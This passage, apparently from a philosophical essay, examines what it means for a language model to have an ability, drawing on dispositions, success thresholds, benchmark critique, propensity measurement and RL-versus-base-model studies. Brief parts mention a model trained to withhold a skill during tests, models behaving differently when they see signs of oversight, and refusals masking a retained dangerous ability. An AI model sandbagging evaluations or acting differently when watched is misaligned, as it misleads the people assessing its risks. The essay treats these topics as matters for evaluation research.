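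Refusal training doesn't make anything impossible in such a strong sense. More training could reverse it, and with untruncated sampling every text that fits the length limit has a nonzero probability. In practice, "never" means too rarely for anyone to notice. If testers draw 10,000 samples and see no attempt, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or about 300 attempts in a million similar requests.

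Two models that refuse equally well may also differ inside. The mechanism that would write the text may be intact in one, where the refusal only stops it from starting, but destroyed by training in the other. Harding and Sharadin's procedure can't distinguish them by behaviour alone, because neither model ever makes an attempt that could be scored. The first model still has what Lewis calls a causal basis, an internal property that, together with an attempt, would produce the text, so it keeps a competence that the second model has lost. The same distinction would apply to a model whose developers had trained it to withhold a skill during tests.

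A company that offers the two models only through its own website could treat them alike as long as the refusals hold, but not if it plans to publish the weights, because other people could then change them.

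## Ability as a matter of degree

Dispositions come in degrees, so a refusing model may have kept an ability only in part. A wine glass is more fragile than a beer mug, and a model can get better at a task without becoming perfect at it. The simple conditional analysis can't account for these differences of degree, because "it would break if someone dropped it" is either true or false.

In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), David Manley and Ryan Wasserman replace the single conditional with a proportion. On their view, a glass is disposed to break when dropped if and only if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which someone drops it. The cases differ in height, angle, surface and so on, but the laws of nature and the glass's internal structure stay the same. An object that would break in a larger proportion of such cases is more fragile.

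They imagine a block of concrete that survives almost any fall but shatters if it lands on one particular corner at the right angle. The block isn't fragile, because it breaks in only one case among many. Conversely, a crystal glass is still fragile even if it would survive one peculiar fall. Masks such as packing, which would protect the glass, make little difference to whether it is fragile because most of the cases don't include them. A model that succeeds at a task only with one odd prompt is like the concrete block, in that a single exceptional case isn't enough to give it the ability.

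### Counting problems or counting samples

Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* describes a difficulty that chance raises for measuring fragility by the proportion of cases in which an object would break. Suppose a plate has a 99% chance of breaking however someone drops it. Because it might survive any given drop, there is arguably no drop on which it *would* break. The proportion of cases in which it would break is then zero, and the plate doesn't count as fragile. The same difficulty arises for a sampled language model on almost any problem, because there is nearly always some chance that it will go wrong.

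Manley and Wasserman suggest counting the cases in which the plate would *probably* break. Vetter prefers to describe each case in enough detail to include the outcome of the drop, so that the plate breaks in 99% of the cases. For a language model, Manley and Wasserman's approach means counting the problems that the model would probably solve, while Vetter's means counting successful samples.

Vetter defends her version as simpler because it needs only one threshold, while the other version needs one for "probably" and another for the proportion of cases. She adds that defenders of the other version could justify the extra complexity by showing that it explains something.

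Language models may provide the justification. The two models in the earlier example both score 50%, but one has an even chance on each of 100 problems, while the other always solves the same 50 and never solves the rest. Vetter's count does not distinguish them. If "probably" means at least 80% of the time, the first model can solve none of the problems and the second can solve 50. Over eight attempts per problem, the first gets at least one answer right on 99.6% of problems but all eight right on only 0.4%, while the second scores 50% on both measures. Vetter's count can also capture this difference, but only if testers apply it to each problem separately.

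### Enough success in the relevant situations

In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) argues that having an ability requires success in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which the person intends to act. A good golfer can therefore miss an easy putt and still have the ability to make it. Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate and distinguishes it from a person's track record, which covers only the attempts they have actually made. A beginner who has thrown three darts and hit the bull three times has a perfect track record but probably a low modal success rate.

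As with Jane's bike, the context determines which situations are relevant. For Jaster, it also determines how much success is enough. A friend who asks whether Maria can translate from Portuguese may not mind a few mistakes, but a court that needs an interpreter would require much more accuracy. The friend can therefore say that Maria can translate, and the court that she can't, without disagreeing about how well she does it.

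This account suits language models unusually well. Nobody can return a golfer to exactly the state he was in before a putt, so estimates of his modal success rate always involve some guesswork. But testers can give a model the same prompt as often as they like, with identical weights, and each sample shows what happens in one of the possible situations. If 8 of 10 samples are correct, the true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. If 80 of 100 are correct, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. More samples only improve the estimate for the prompts and problems tested, though, and someone still has to decide which ones are relevant.

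Jaster's formula mentions intentions, by which she means mental states that typically start an action. She avoids the word "tries" because trying may itself be an action, in which case the ability to try would also need explaining. For abilities that don't involve action, such as smelling, she has a parallel formula with triggers other than intentions. With a language model, testers could replace intentions with attempts in the thin sense, which they can identify from its outputs.

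The formula also implies that people lack an ability if they can't form the intention to exercise it. If Betty is in a coma in all the relevant situations, she never intends to raise her arm, so there is no proportion of successes that could be high enough, and she lacks the ability. By the same reasoning, a model lacks the ability to do a harmful task if no relevant prompt gets it to attempt the task. A tester who considers role-play prompts relevant may find some attempts and conclude that the model has the ability.

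Success itself can be better or worse. One pianist may get through a sonata every time but play it woodenly, while another sometimes breaks down and otherwise plays it beautifully. Jaster separates reliability from achievement and combines them in a deliberately simple model:

overall success rate = (m × reliability) + (n × achievement)

The weights m and n and the way of scoring achievement both depend on what matters in the context. A fund manager's average result usually matters most, but an emergency doctor's worst result may matter more. For Usain Bolt's record, only his best performance counts. For a model, achievement hardly matters in a sum, which is either right or wrong, but it matters a great deal in an essay.

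### How the threshold changes the verdict

Whether the model whose success rate on a problem rose from 2% to 80% with training can solve that problem depends on the success rate we require. If we require 1%, the model could already solve it before training. If we require 50%, training gave it the ability. If we require 95%, it still can't solve the problem.

If the threshold for ability is low, a model can meet it by guessing. A high threshold can be hard to meet in practice, especially when a task has many steps. If an automated job has eight independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and a mistake in any step ruins the result, the whole job succeeds only about 17% of the time (0.8^8). To finish it 95% of the time, the model would need a success rate of about 99.4% on every step.

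METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long various tasks, mostly in software, take skilled people. Its best-known measure, a model's horizon, is the task length at which the model's success rate falls to a chosen threshold. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success. At 80% success, its horizon was 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long.

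These horizons are two points on one curve. METR assumes that success declines along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, on a scale where each doubling in length covers the same distance. The two horizons then imply a success rate of about 63% on two-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks. They also imply that the model would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven seconds, but that figure is unreliable, because small errors in the curve's shape change the estimate a lot so far from its middle.

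### What a benchmark average measures

METR's horizons at least relate success to a property of the tasks, whereas most benchmark scores are just the percentage of correct answers. Voudouris and colleagues argue that such percentages don't measure capabilities at all.

They treat a capability as a disposition, and describe it with a function:

p(v | π, θ)

A disposition is the probability of a behaviour v, such as a correct answer, given the features π of the situation and the internal properties θ of the system. For a glass's fragility, π would include the force of a blow. To measure a disposition, testers hold the system fixed, vary π and record how the probability changes. They need evidence that the features in π cause the change, but don't need to know the mechanism inside the system.

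Voudouris and colleagues compare benchmarking to taking the temperature of a cup of tea without a theory of heat. Someone dips a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and several tubes of unknown liquids, each with a single mark, into the tea. They note whether the chocolate melts, whether each person flinches and whether each liquid passes its mark. Five of the eight tests are positive, so they report the tea's temperature as 62.5%.

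Hotter tea would generally get a higher score, so the number has some meaning. But it depends on which objects were at hand, and it provides no way to extend the scale to hotter liquids. According to Voudouris and colleagues, a score of 62.5% on MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems, has the same defects when used to measure mathematical capability.

An invented example shows what an average can hide. Two models take a test with equal numbers of arithmetic problems at four lengths.

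| Steps in the problem | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 70% |
| 4 | 95% | 65% |
| 8 | 50% | 60% |
| 16 | 5% | 55% |
| Average | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Model A does very well on short problems and very badly on long ones, while B makes mistakes at every length. If "can" requires 80% success, A can do problems of up to four steps and B can't do any. If it requires 50%, A can do problems of up to eight steps and B up to sixteen. The averages also depend on the mix of problems. If the testers add 32-step problems, of which A solves none and B solves half, A's average falls to 50% and B's only to 60%.

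Voudouris and colleagues also complain that testers often don't specify what they are testing. A score may reflect the model, its system prompt, its filters and its tools together. In studies of whether AI helps people do something dangerous, the result also depends on the people's skill and motivation. They cite a review of 445 benchmarks, which found that fewer than one in six of them used statistical tests to support comparisons.

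Voudouris and colleagues accept that average scores are useful for narrow engineering purposes. If a company's problems resemble those in a benchmark, the average is a reasonable guide to which model will solve more of them. But a score of 62.5% doesn't predict how a model will do on a different mix of problems.

### Difficulty inferred from failure

Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, tries to do better by estimating how difficult each question is. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, each system has an ability θ (a single number here) and each question has a difficulty b:

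P(success) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

A system whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher. A computer program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which systems answered which questions correctly.

Voudouris and colleagues object to using these estimates without any theory of what makes questions hard. A question gets a high difficulty estimate just because many systems failed it. If equally many systems fail a long multiplication and a question about an obscure battle, the two get the same estimate, although one requires calculation and the other knowledge. The estimate doesn't show why either question is hard, and wouldn't help anyone write a new one of the same difficulty.

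Another complaint is that a system's measured ability depends on which other systems are in the table. This complaint is stronger when the Rasch model fits the data badly, for example because one system is good at algebra and bad at geometry while another is the reverse. If the model fits exactly, the distance between two systems' abilities is the same on every question. Adding more systems may then shift the zero point of the scale, but shouldn't change that distance except through estimation error.

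The statistical method can also work alongside a theory. Psychologists who study working memory ask people to remember items while dealing with distractions, and they can predict that the test will be harder if the distractors are the same items in a different order. Some versions of item response theory, such as the linear logistic test model, calculate difficulty from properties of the questions. Voudouris and colleagues accept that such versions can generalise to new cases.

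### Measuring a capability in four steps

Their own proposal has four steps:

1. Specify the system, for example a base model alone or a chatbot with its filters and tools.
2. Propose which features of the situation affect the behaviour.
3. Define a scale for each feature before testing, without using the system's results.
4. Vary these features, test repeatedly and estimate how the probability of the behaviour changes.

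For arithmetic, the features might be the number of steps, the number of digits and how much carrying a problem involves. The result is a function that relates these features to the probability of a correct answer, rather than a single score. Testers could use it to discover that a model copes with long numbers but not with many steps, or that it copes with either alone but not with both together. They can still summarise the function, for instance by giving the largest number of steps at which the model remains highly reliable.

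Jiang and Zhai's test with people in a line comes close to this, since it gives a model's accuracy at each length of line. METR's measure also partly follows the steps, because the time a task takes people doesn't depend on how models do. But that time may not reflect how hard the task is for a model. Copying out 300 addresses could take a person longer than finding a subtle bug, and still be easier for a model.

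Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody has a mature theory of what makes problems difficult for language models. They compare the situation to early work on thermometers, when scientists made progress despite mistaken theories of heat. That is a fair reason to start measuring, but early measurements may leave out the feature that matters most. Their arithmetic example is an illustration, and they don't report any results from it.

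### What a model tends to do

Voudouris and colleagues use the same function for propensities, but the features that matter in π are incentives instead of task demands. These incentives include whether the user seems desperate and whether the model has evidence that someone is monitoring it.

Their example of a propensity is odd because they call it honesty but would record whether a model gives advice it isn't supposed to give. A model could be honest whether it gave truthful advice or openly refused. The example is better understood as a test of whether a model keeps to its rules under pressure. Testers would vary how strongly the user justifies the request, how urgent it seems and whether there are signs of oversight. These changes affect whether the model gives the advice but leave its ability to give it unchanged.

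One change to a prompt can affect both whether a model attempts a task and how well it does it. Putting a request inside a long story may make the model more likely to attempt the task, but the extra text may also make mistakes more likely. Testers would have to count attempts separately from successes to tell the two effects apart.

In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguish propensities from capabilities in another way. More capability generally helps, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These pay $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second option is best. A very cautious model will take the $10 and a reckless one will gamble on the $500. Both get the answer wrong, even if they can do the arithmetic.

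For each question, they define a band of suitable levels from l to u. The chance of success for a model with propensity θ is then

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, a controls how steep the sides of the band are, and A adjusts the height so that the chance is 1 in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues set a so that the chance is close to 50% at each end of the band. If there is no upper limit, the formula becomes the usual curve for a capability, where more is always better.

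They wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities, including risk aversion and a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 estimated the suitable band for each question. They then used system prompts to push models towards either extreme, and the measured propensities usually moved as intended, though one model, Nemotron, hardly responded to prompts about introversion.

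To test whether propensities help to predict success, they trained a program to predict which questions each model would get right. They gave it either the capabilities each question required or both capabilities and propensities, and scored its predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On six existing benchmarks, when the program had been trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, adding propensities improved the average score by 0.0015, which could easily be chance. When it hadn't been trained on the benchmark being predicted, the improvement was 0.019, and it occurred for 10 of 12 models. This is some evidence that propensities affect test scores, but the effect is small.

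The approach also depends on how well a language model can identify the right band. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 28 propensities, using questions that GPT-4o wrote for particular bands. When GPT-5.1 judged the bands without seeing the intended ones, it matched both ends exactly for 30.5% of 8,374 questions. For 83.2%, both ends were within one level of the intended ones on a seven-level scale. That may be good enough for rough profiles, but many bands are only a few levels wide.

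Sometimes a model can do something easily but almost never does it. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) asked GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 150 short stories and 150 pieces of practical advice. None of the 300 outputs solved a problem by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything similar. When asked for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 80% to 87% of trials.

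Shigemura concludes that the models suppress this content, but the study was exploratory. Shigemura judged all the outputs alone, used the models' ordinary web interfaces and added the direct requests without preregistering them. Doubtful cases were counted as having a normal explanation. The study also didn't compare the models with human writers, who may rarely end stories this way either, so the models might be imitating what people usually write. Listing miraculous endings is also a different task from using one well in a story. The results do show that a model can have a success rate of zero with ordinary prompts and still readily produce the content when asked for it directly.

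### From safe tasks to dangerous ones

Testers can't ask a model to attack a power grid to see whether it succeeds. Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring the model on harmless tasks that share the relevant features, then extrapolating, much as engineers estimate how much load a bridge will bear without loading it until it collapses. For a cyberattack, testers might vary how many steps the harmless tasks involve and how much specialist knowledge they require.

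Voudouris and colleagues propose this but report no test of it. They say the main scientific challenge is finding features that harmless and dangerous tasks share. Engineers are in a better position because they have broken many samples of the same steel and know how it behaves near its limit.

Even with the right features, a prediction can depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose a model solves harmless problems of two, four and eight steps about 90%, 81% and 66% of the time. These rates fit the assumption that it gets each step right 95% of the time. An S-shaped curve of the kind METR uses also fits each rate to within half a percentage point. For a dangerous task of 128 steps, however, the 95% assumption predicts a success rate of 0.14%, while the S-shaped curve predicts about 8%. Someone who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 13% chance of succeeding at least once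 on the lower estimate, and would almost certainly succeed on the higher one.

Testers could reduce this uncertainty with harmless long tasks. They could predict a model's success on 128-step problems from its results on short ones, then check. If these predictions kept failing, testers would have no reason to trust them for dangerous tasks. Repeated success in several unrelated fields would make extrapolation to a dangerous field more credible, though testers would still be assuming that the dangerous field is no different.

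That assumption could be wrong. A dangerous task may require practical knowledge that none of the harmless ones involve, in which case extrapolation would overestimate the model's ability. Or the task may have a shortcut that lets a model skip most of the steps, in which case extrapolation would underestimate it.

The method does help with models that refuse, because harmless tasks don't trigger refusals and so testers can measure how well a model does when it tries. But if training had removed only the specialised knowledge needed for the dangerous task, the model might do just as well on the harmless tasks as a model that kept this knowledge but refused to use it. Testers would then predict the same dangerous ability for both.

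## Having an ability and being able to acquire it

A little more training might distinguish those two models. The one that kept its specialist knowledge should start using it almost at once, while the other would have to relearn it. With enough training, though, the second model would also succeed, and so would a model that never had the knowledge. Success after training therefore shows that a model could acquire an ability, not that it already had it.

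Aristotle drew this distinction in *De Anima* (book II, chapter 5), using the example of grammar, which for him meant reading and writing. In one sense, any human being is able to know grammar, because humans can learn it. In another sense, only people who have learned it have the ability, and they can use it whenever they like if nothing outside prevents them. Someone recognising a particular letter A is actually using the knowledge. Teaching has to change a pupil before the pupil knows grammar, but someone who already knows it can start reading without another lesson. Aristotle adds that when we say a boy could be a general, we mean something different from when we say it of a grown man.

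A trained tennis player without a racquet is like the person who knows grammar and isn't reading. A network with random weights is like the pupil before the first lesson. Language models often fall somewhere between the two. Suppose a model translates badly into some dialect when a user simply asks it to, but does well after one of the following:

- fifty translated sentences in the prompt
- brief fine-tuning on a few hundred sentences
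- months of training on millions of sentences

If the model needed months of training to use the dialect, it presumably learned the dialect then, and beforehand it was in the pupil's position. The fifty sentences in the prompt don't change its weights, which suggests that it already knew the dialect and only needed a cue, though a model can also learn from a prompt. If the testers invented the dialect last week, the model must be relying on the prompt, and beforehand it had only the ability to learn from examples.

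Testers can check whether the model already knew the language by having it translate words that appear in none of the fifty example sentences. If it translates them correctly, and nobody could guess them from the examples, it must have known them already. Testers can also vary the number of examples. Accuracy that levels off after two examples suggests that they only showed the model what the task was, while accuracy that rises steadily up to fifty suggests that the model learned from them.

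A model that did know the dialect may still be able to show it only in unusual conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Simon Kittle's distinction between global abilities, which people can exercise in a wide range of circumstances, and local ones, which they can exercise only in a narrow range. A tennis player who can serve only in still air on a well-kept court has a local ability, as does a model that needs fifty examples to show that it knows the dialect.

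### What fine-tuning can show

Brief fine-tuning is the hardest of the three cases. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights, so they hold that fine-tuning produces a new model. They see no difference in kind between adjusting an old model and training a new one that starts from the old model's weights. On this view, the fine-tuned model's success is not, strictly speaking, the original model's success.

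They still allow fine-tuning as indirect evidence. If a model succeeds after fine-tuning that took very little computation compared with its original training, this suggests that it had the ability all along. Limited fine-tuning could then replace a long search for the right prompt, and the amount of computation required might measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

Success after fine-tuning is evidence that a model already had an ability only if the fine-tuning was limited. A strong model starts out as a network with random weights and becomes strong through training. If being trainable were enough for having an ability, the random network could already prove theorems and fix bugs. So could any other network of the same design, and the word "ability" would no longer distinguish between them. Anyone who treats fine-tuning as evidence therefore has to say how much of it is allowed.

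One proposal draws the line at changing the weights. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (altering a model's hidden states while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training. This excludes the random network, which no prompt will help. But the line is less sharp than it looks. Steering often adds a fixed set of numbers to the hidden state at every token. Many models already add constants in the same way, and those constants are part of the weights, so an engineer could get exactly the same behaviour by changing them. The capability would then count as latent or absent depending on how the engineer made the change.

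A limit on computation avoids this problem, but it would count some newly learned abilities as ones the model already had. Suppose the limit is 0.01% of the original training, and the original training used 15 trillion tokens. That allows 1.5 billion tokens of fine-tuning, roughly what a person would read in 25 years at eight hours a day. A model could learn a lot from that. A smaller limit wouldn't solve this, because some things take almost no time to learn. A model can learn an office door code that it didn't know before from a few repetitions of one sentence. The same example counts against limits on the amount of data.

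It seems better to ask what the fine-tuning data contain. If a few hundred examples of English conversation make a base model answer chemistry questions correctly, the chemistry can't have come from the examples, though it might have if the examples were chemistry questions with worked answers. This test also has an exception, because programs have learned to play Go by starting with random play and using only the results of their own games. They had no examples of good play to learn from, yet nobody thinks they could already play well at the start.

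Fine-tuning is good evidence of an earlier ability when it is brief, its data don't contain the skill, and the same fine-tuning fails on a comparison model whose original training left the subject out. Even then, the model may have learned the skill quickly without having had it before. Italian speakers learn Spanish faster than most English speakers do because they already know much that is relevant, but they couldn't speak Spanish before the course. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus relearned lists of syllables and used the time he saved to measure what he had retained. He had clearly retained something, but he often couldn't recite a list before relearning it.

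### Trained models against their base models

The test of content is hard to apply to reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, because the model writes its own training examples and the checker only marks them right or wrong. In one set of experiments, Yue and colleagues trained models on 2,000 problems with 8 answers to each, so a single pass yielded 16,000 marks. Those marks hold at most as much information as about 2,000 characters of text, which seems far too little to teach anyone competition mathematics. But the Go programs had only wins and losses to learn from, and many rounds of selection can build something new.

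Yue and colleagues therefore compared trained models with the base models they came from. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion, on six sets of problems ranging from school exercises to the AIME. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on questions about images. In mathematics, the base model got the same prompt as the trained one, with no solved examples.

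The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. Two other trained models, chosen because they do well on the AIME, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind. In one of the researchers' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 kept falling.

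In this study, a model can solve a problem if it produces a correct answer within a limited number of samples. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would also succeed eventually, but point out that their base models needed at most a thousand or so samples. By this measure, reinforcement learning gave the models almost no new abilities and took some away. Even the trained models didn't reliably solve many of the problems that the base models could solve. With each of the six training algorithms Yue and colleagues tried, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

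Yue and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of a text, so it is lower when those probabilities are higher. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had perplexities similar to those of the base model's own lower-perplexity solutions. They conclude that the base model could easily have written the trained model's solutions.

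That conclusion is too strong, because an average can hide a single unlikely step. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model would choose one of them with a probability of only one in a million. That token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by 1.4%, but the base model would need about a million tries to produce it. This is plausible, since the subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes what reinforcement learning adds as "a few decisions the base model would not make". The paper also cites work which found that base models already backtrack and check their answers, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so.

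Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 kept scoring clearly higher than its base model as k rose. The test of content would lead us to expect this, since the stronger model's solutions contain methods that the weaker model lacked.

### Counting only sound solutions

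Xumeng Wen, Zihan Liu and colleagues dispute the comparison in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their objection is the one about right answers reached by faulty reasoning. The measure they propose, CoT-Pass@K, uses the usual formula but leaves such answers out of the count. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.)

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier study. But the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024 on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which came out too late to be in the base model's training data. The difference was much less clear on two easier sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest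 that it did not improve there because its training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

There were too many solutions to read by hand, so an 8-billion-weight model judged the reasoning, several times for each solution. Its mistakes matter more as K grows. If a base model reaches the right answer 50 times by bad reasoning, and the judge wrongly approves 2% of bad reasoning, there is a 64% chance that it approves at least one of the 50. Wrong approvals would mostly help the base model, so they don't explain the gap. Wrong rejections of sound but untidy solutions could explain it, and the researchers checked only some of the judge's verdicts by hand.

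Yue and colleagues had also read solutions themselves, including those to the AIME problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. They found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution for five of six such problems, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are too small to count for much against the larger comparison.

Wen and colleagues offer an explanation of how a checker that grades only the final answer can improve a model's reasoning. Suppose 10% of the model's samples contain sound reasoning, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest reach it 5% of the time. The average reward is then 0.135. Sound samples score 0.765 above this on average and unsound ones 0.085 below, so the update makes sound reasoning more likely. Yue and colleagues accept that training can make a rare success common. But because the argument requires some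 samples to contain sound reasoning from the start, it doesn't explain how training could produce a success that never happened before.

The experimental gap is better evidence of something new, because it means the base model failed to produce a sound solution to some problems in 1,024 attempts. "Can" still means "possible within a limited number of attempts", but now only sound solutions count.

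### Longer training and other rewards

In 2025, the ProRL team tried much longer reinforcement learning and claimed in its paper's title that this "expands reasoning boundaries". The team suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and had kept to a single subject, such as mathematics. According to Wen and colleagues, the team found new patterns of reasoning in the trained model but also acknowledged a loss on pass@k. The two findings are compatible, since a model can gain a method while its answers become less varied. But they concern different senses of "can", because a new pattern of reasoning is evidence of a change in competence, while pass@k measures whether the model succeeds within a fixed number of attempts.

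*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports both sides. It looked at 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model got wrong with greedy decoding before training but right afterwards. With 64 samples per problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once. On average, 23.5% of its samples were correct, so one greedy failure was poor evidence that it couldn't solve a problem. Early training mostly taught the required answer format. When training continued for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient marking, which suggests that the reasoning also improved modestly.

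*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. It calls this crossover "the whole story". But the pass@64 figures would correspond to solving 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may reflect a single problem.

Some of the gain in pass@1 from outcome RL comes from finishing within the token limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a problem as evidence of new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its samples and got every one wrong, so that running out of tokens isn't mistaken for ignorance. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail all eight samples 43% of the time, so the test should credit training with too many new abilities rather than too few. Even so, the paper's subtitle summarizes the result as "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach". These terms correspond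 to three different senses of "can". A model that now finishes shows an ability that the token limit had hidden, a more reliable model succeeds often enough to meet a higher threshold, and a model with more reach solves problems that used to be beyond it.

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from changes in how models are trained. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a behaviour that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, produced about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when it rewarded only complete success, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. The trained model sometimes combined partial steps into solutions unlike those the researchers already had.

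The paper presents this as a challenge to the view that reinforcement learning only selects from what a base model can already do. But a behaviour with a 0.5% success rate has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 256 samples, so on the possibility account the base model could already do it. The new solutions are better evidence against that view if the base model never wrote anything like them. The experiment also shows that how easily a model acquires an ability depends on how it is taught, which is another reason not to treat trainability as a property of the model alone.

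*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* claims to go beyond the base model by using a curriculum, which usually means starting with easier problems. Partial rewards and easier problems may both help because they give the model something to learn from before it can do the whole task.

Multi-turn tasks, in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again, are the clearest exception to the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. They had suggested that such interaction might be what earlier training lacked. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. This held for three training algorithms and several models, on tasks that included crossing a frozen lake in a simple game and writing code over several rounds.

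A model can hold a lasting lead on pass@k without having learned any new step. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and training raises the success rate on each step from 70% to 95%. The success rate on the whole task then rises from 0.08% to 36%. With 256 attempts, the base model has an 18% chance of at least one success, while the trained model is almost certain of one. The base model could already do every step, so *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* would call this a sharpening of primitives (the basic steps). By that paper's thresholds, the result could still count as a move from near impossibility towards reliable success.

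### Two ways from 3% to 60%

Training can also produce the same rise in score in different ways. Take models A and B from the earlier example, which both scored 3%, and suppose that all the questions are equally hard. Before training, A tries each question in 5% of samples and succeeds in 60% of its attempts, while B always tries and succeeds 3% of the time. After training, both score 60%. A now always tries, and its success rate per attempt is still 60%. B tries as often as before, but its success rate per attempt has risen from 3% to 60%.

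The table gives the verdicts on these models and on the one that went from 2% to 80%. It takes 50% as reliable enough.

| What "can" means | A: tries more often | B: succeeds more often | From 2% to 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the internal competence | Probably could before | Depends on the mechanism | Depends on the mechanism |
| Produces a sound solution within 256 samples | Could before | Could before | Could before |
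| Would succeed if it tried | Could before | Gained the ability | Gained it, if it always tried |
| Is disposed to succeed when it tries | Could before | Gained it, unless something masked it | Gained it, if it always tried and nothing masked it |
| Succeeds in at least 50% of attempts | Could before | Gained the ability | Gained it, if it always tried |
| Succeeds in at least 50% of samples | Gained the ability | Gained the ability | Gained the ability |

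The verdicts in the second row assume that some of the early successes were sound. As in the earlier example, neither possibility nor the plain success rate in the last row can distinguish A from B. If reliability required 80%, neither A nor B would have the ability on any of the last four accounts, even now.

Whether a model is competent depends on what happens inside it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a view on which a model has a capability for addition if it contains any circuit that can add, even if the circuit is never active. Read literally, this view would count a huge random network as having the capability if a few of its parts happened to add, so it needs a limit too. On this view, A probably had the circuit before training and rarely used it.

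B could have improved in more than one way. If each question takes 37 steps, B's success rate on each step might have risen from 91% to 98.6%, and training would only have reduced its slips. The same paper distinguishes capabilities that are absent, partially present and robustly present, and in this case B's capability would have been partially present from the start. Alternatively, B might once have found a decisive idea by chance in 3% of samples and now have a method for finding it, which looks much more like learning something new.

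Someone who had only the two original models and their scores could tell them apart by fine-tuning each briefly on questions from an unrelated subject. This training would teach them to attempt questions but not how to solve the ones being tested, so A's score should rise sharply and B's should barely change.

A mask would complicate the verdict on B. Suppose B ran out of tokens in most of its attempts before training, and training taught it to write shorter solutions. A longer token limit would have raised its score without training, so a defender of dispositions would say that B could solve the questions all along. The conditional analysis, as Harding and Sharadin apply it, would give the same verdict, because the longer limit is just another background condition.

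Whether the model that went from 2% to 80% already had the ability depends on how the other 98% of its early samples failed. They may have been unrelated text, solutions cut off by the length limit, long arguments with one slip, or attempts that never came near the key idea. If the researchers kept those samples, they can read them to find out.
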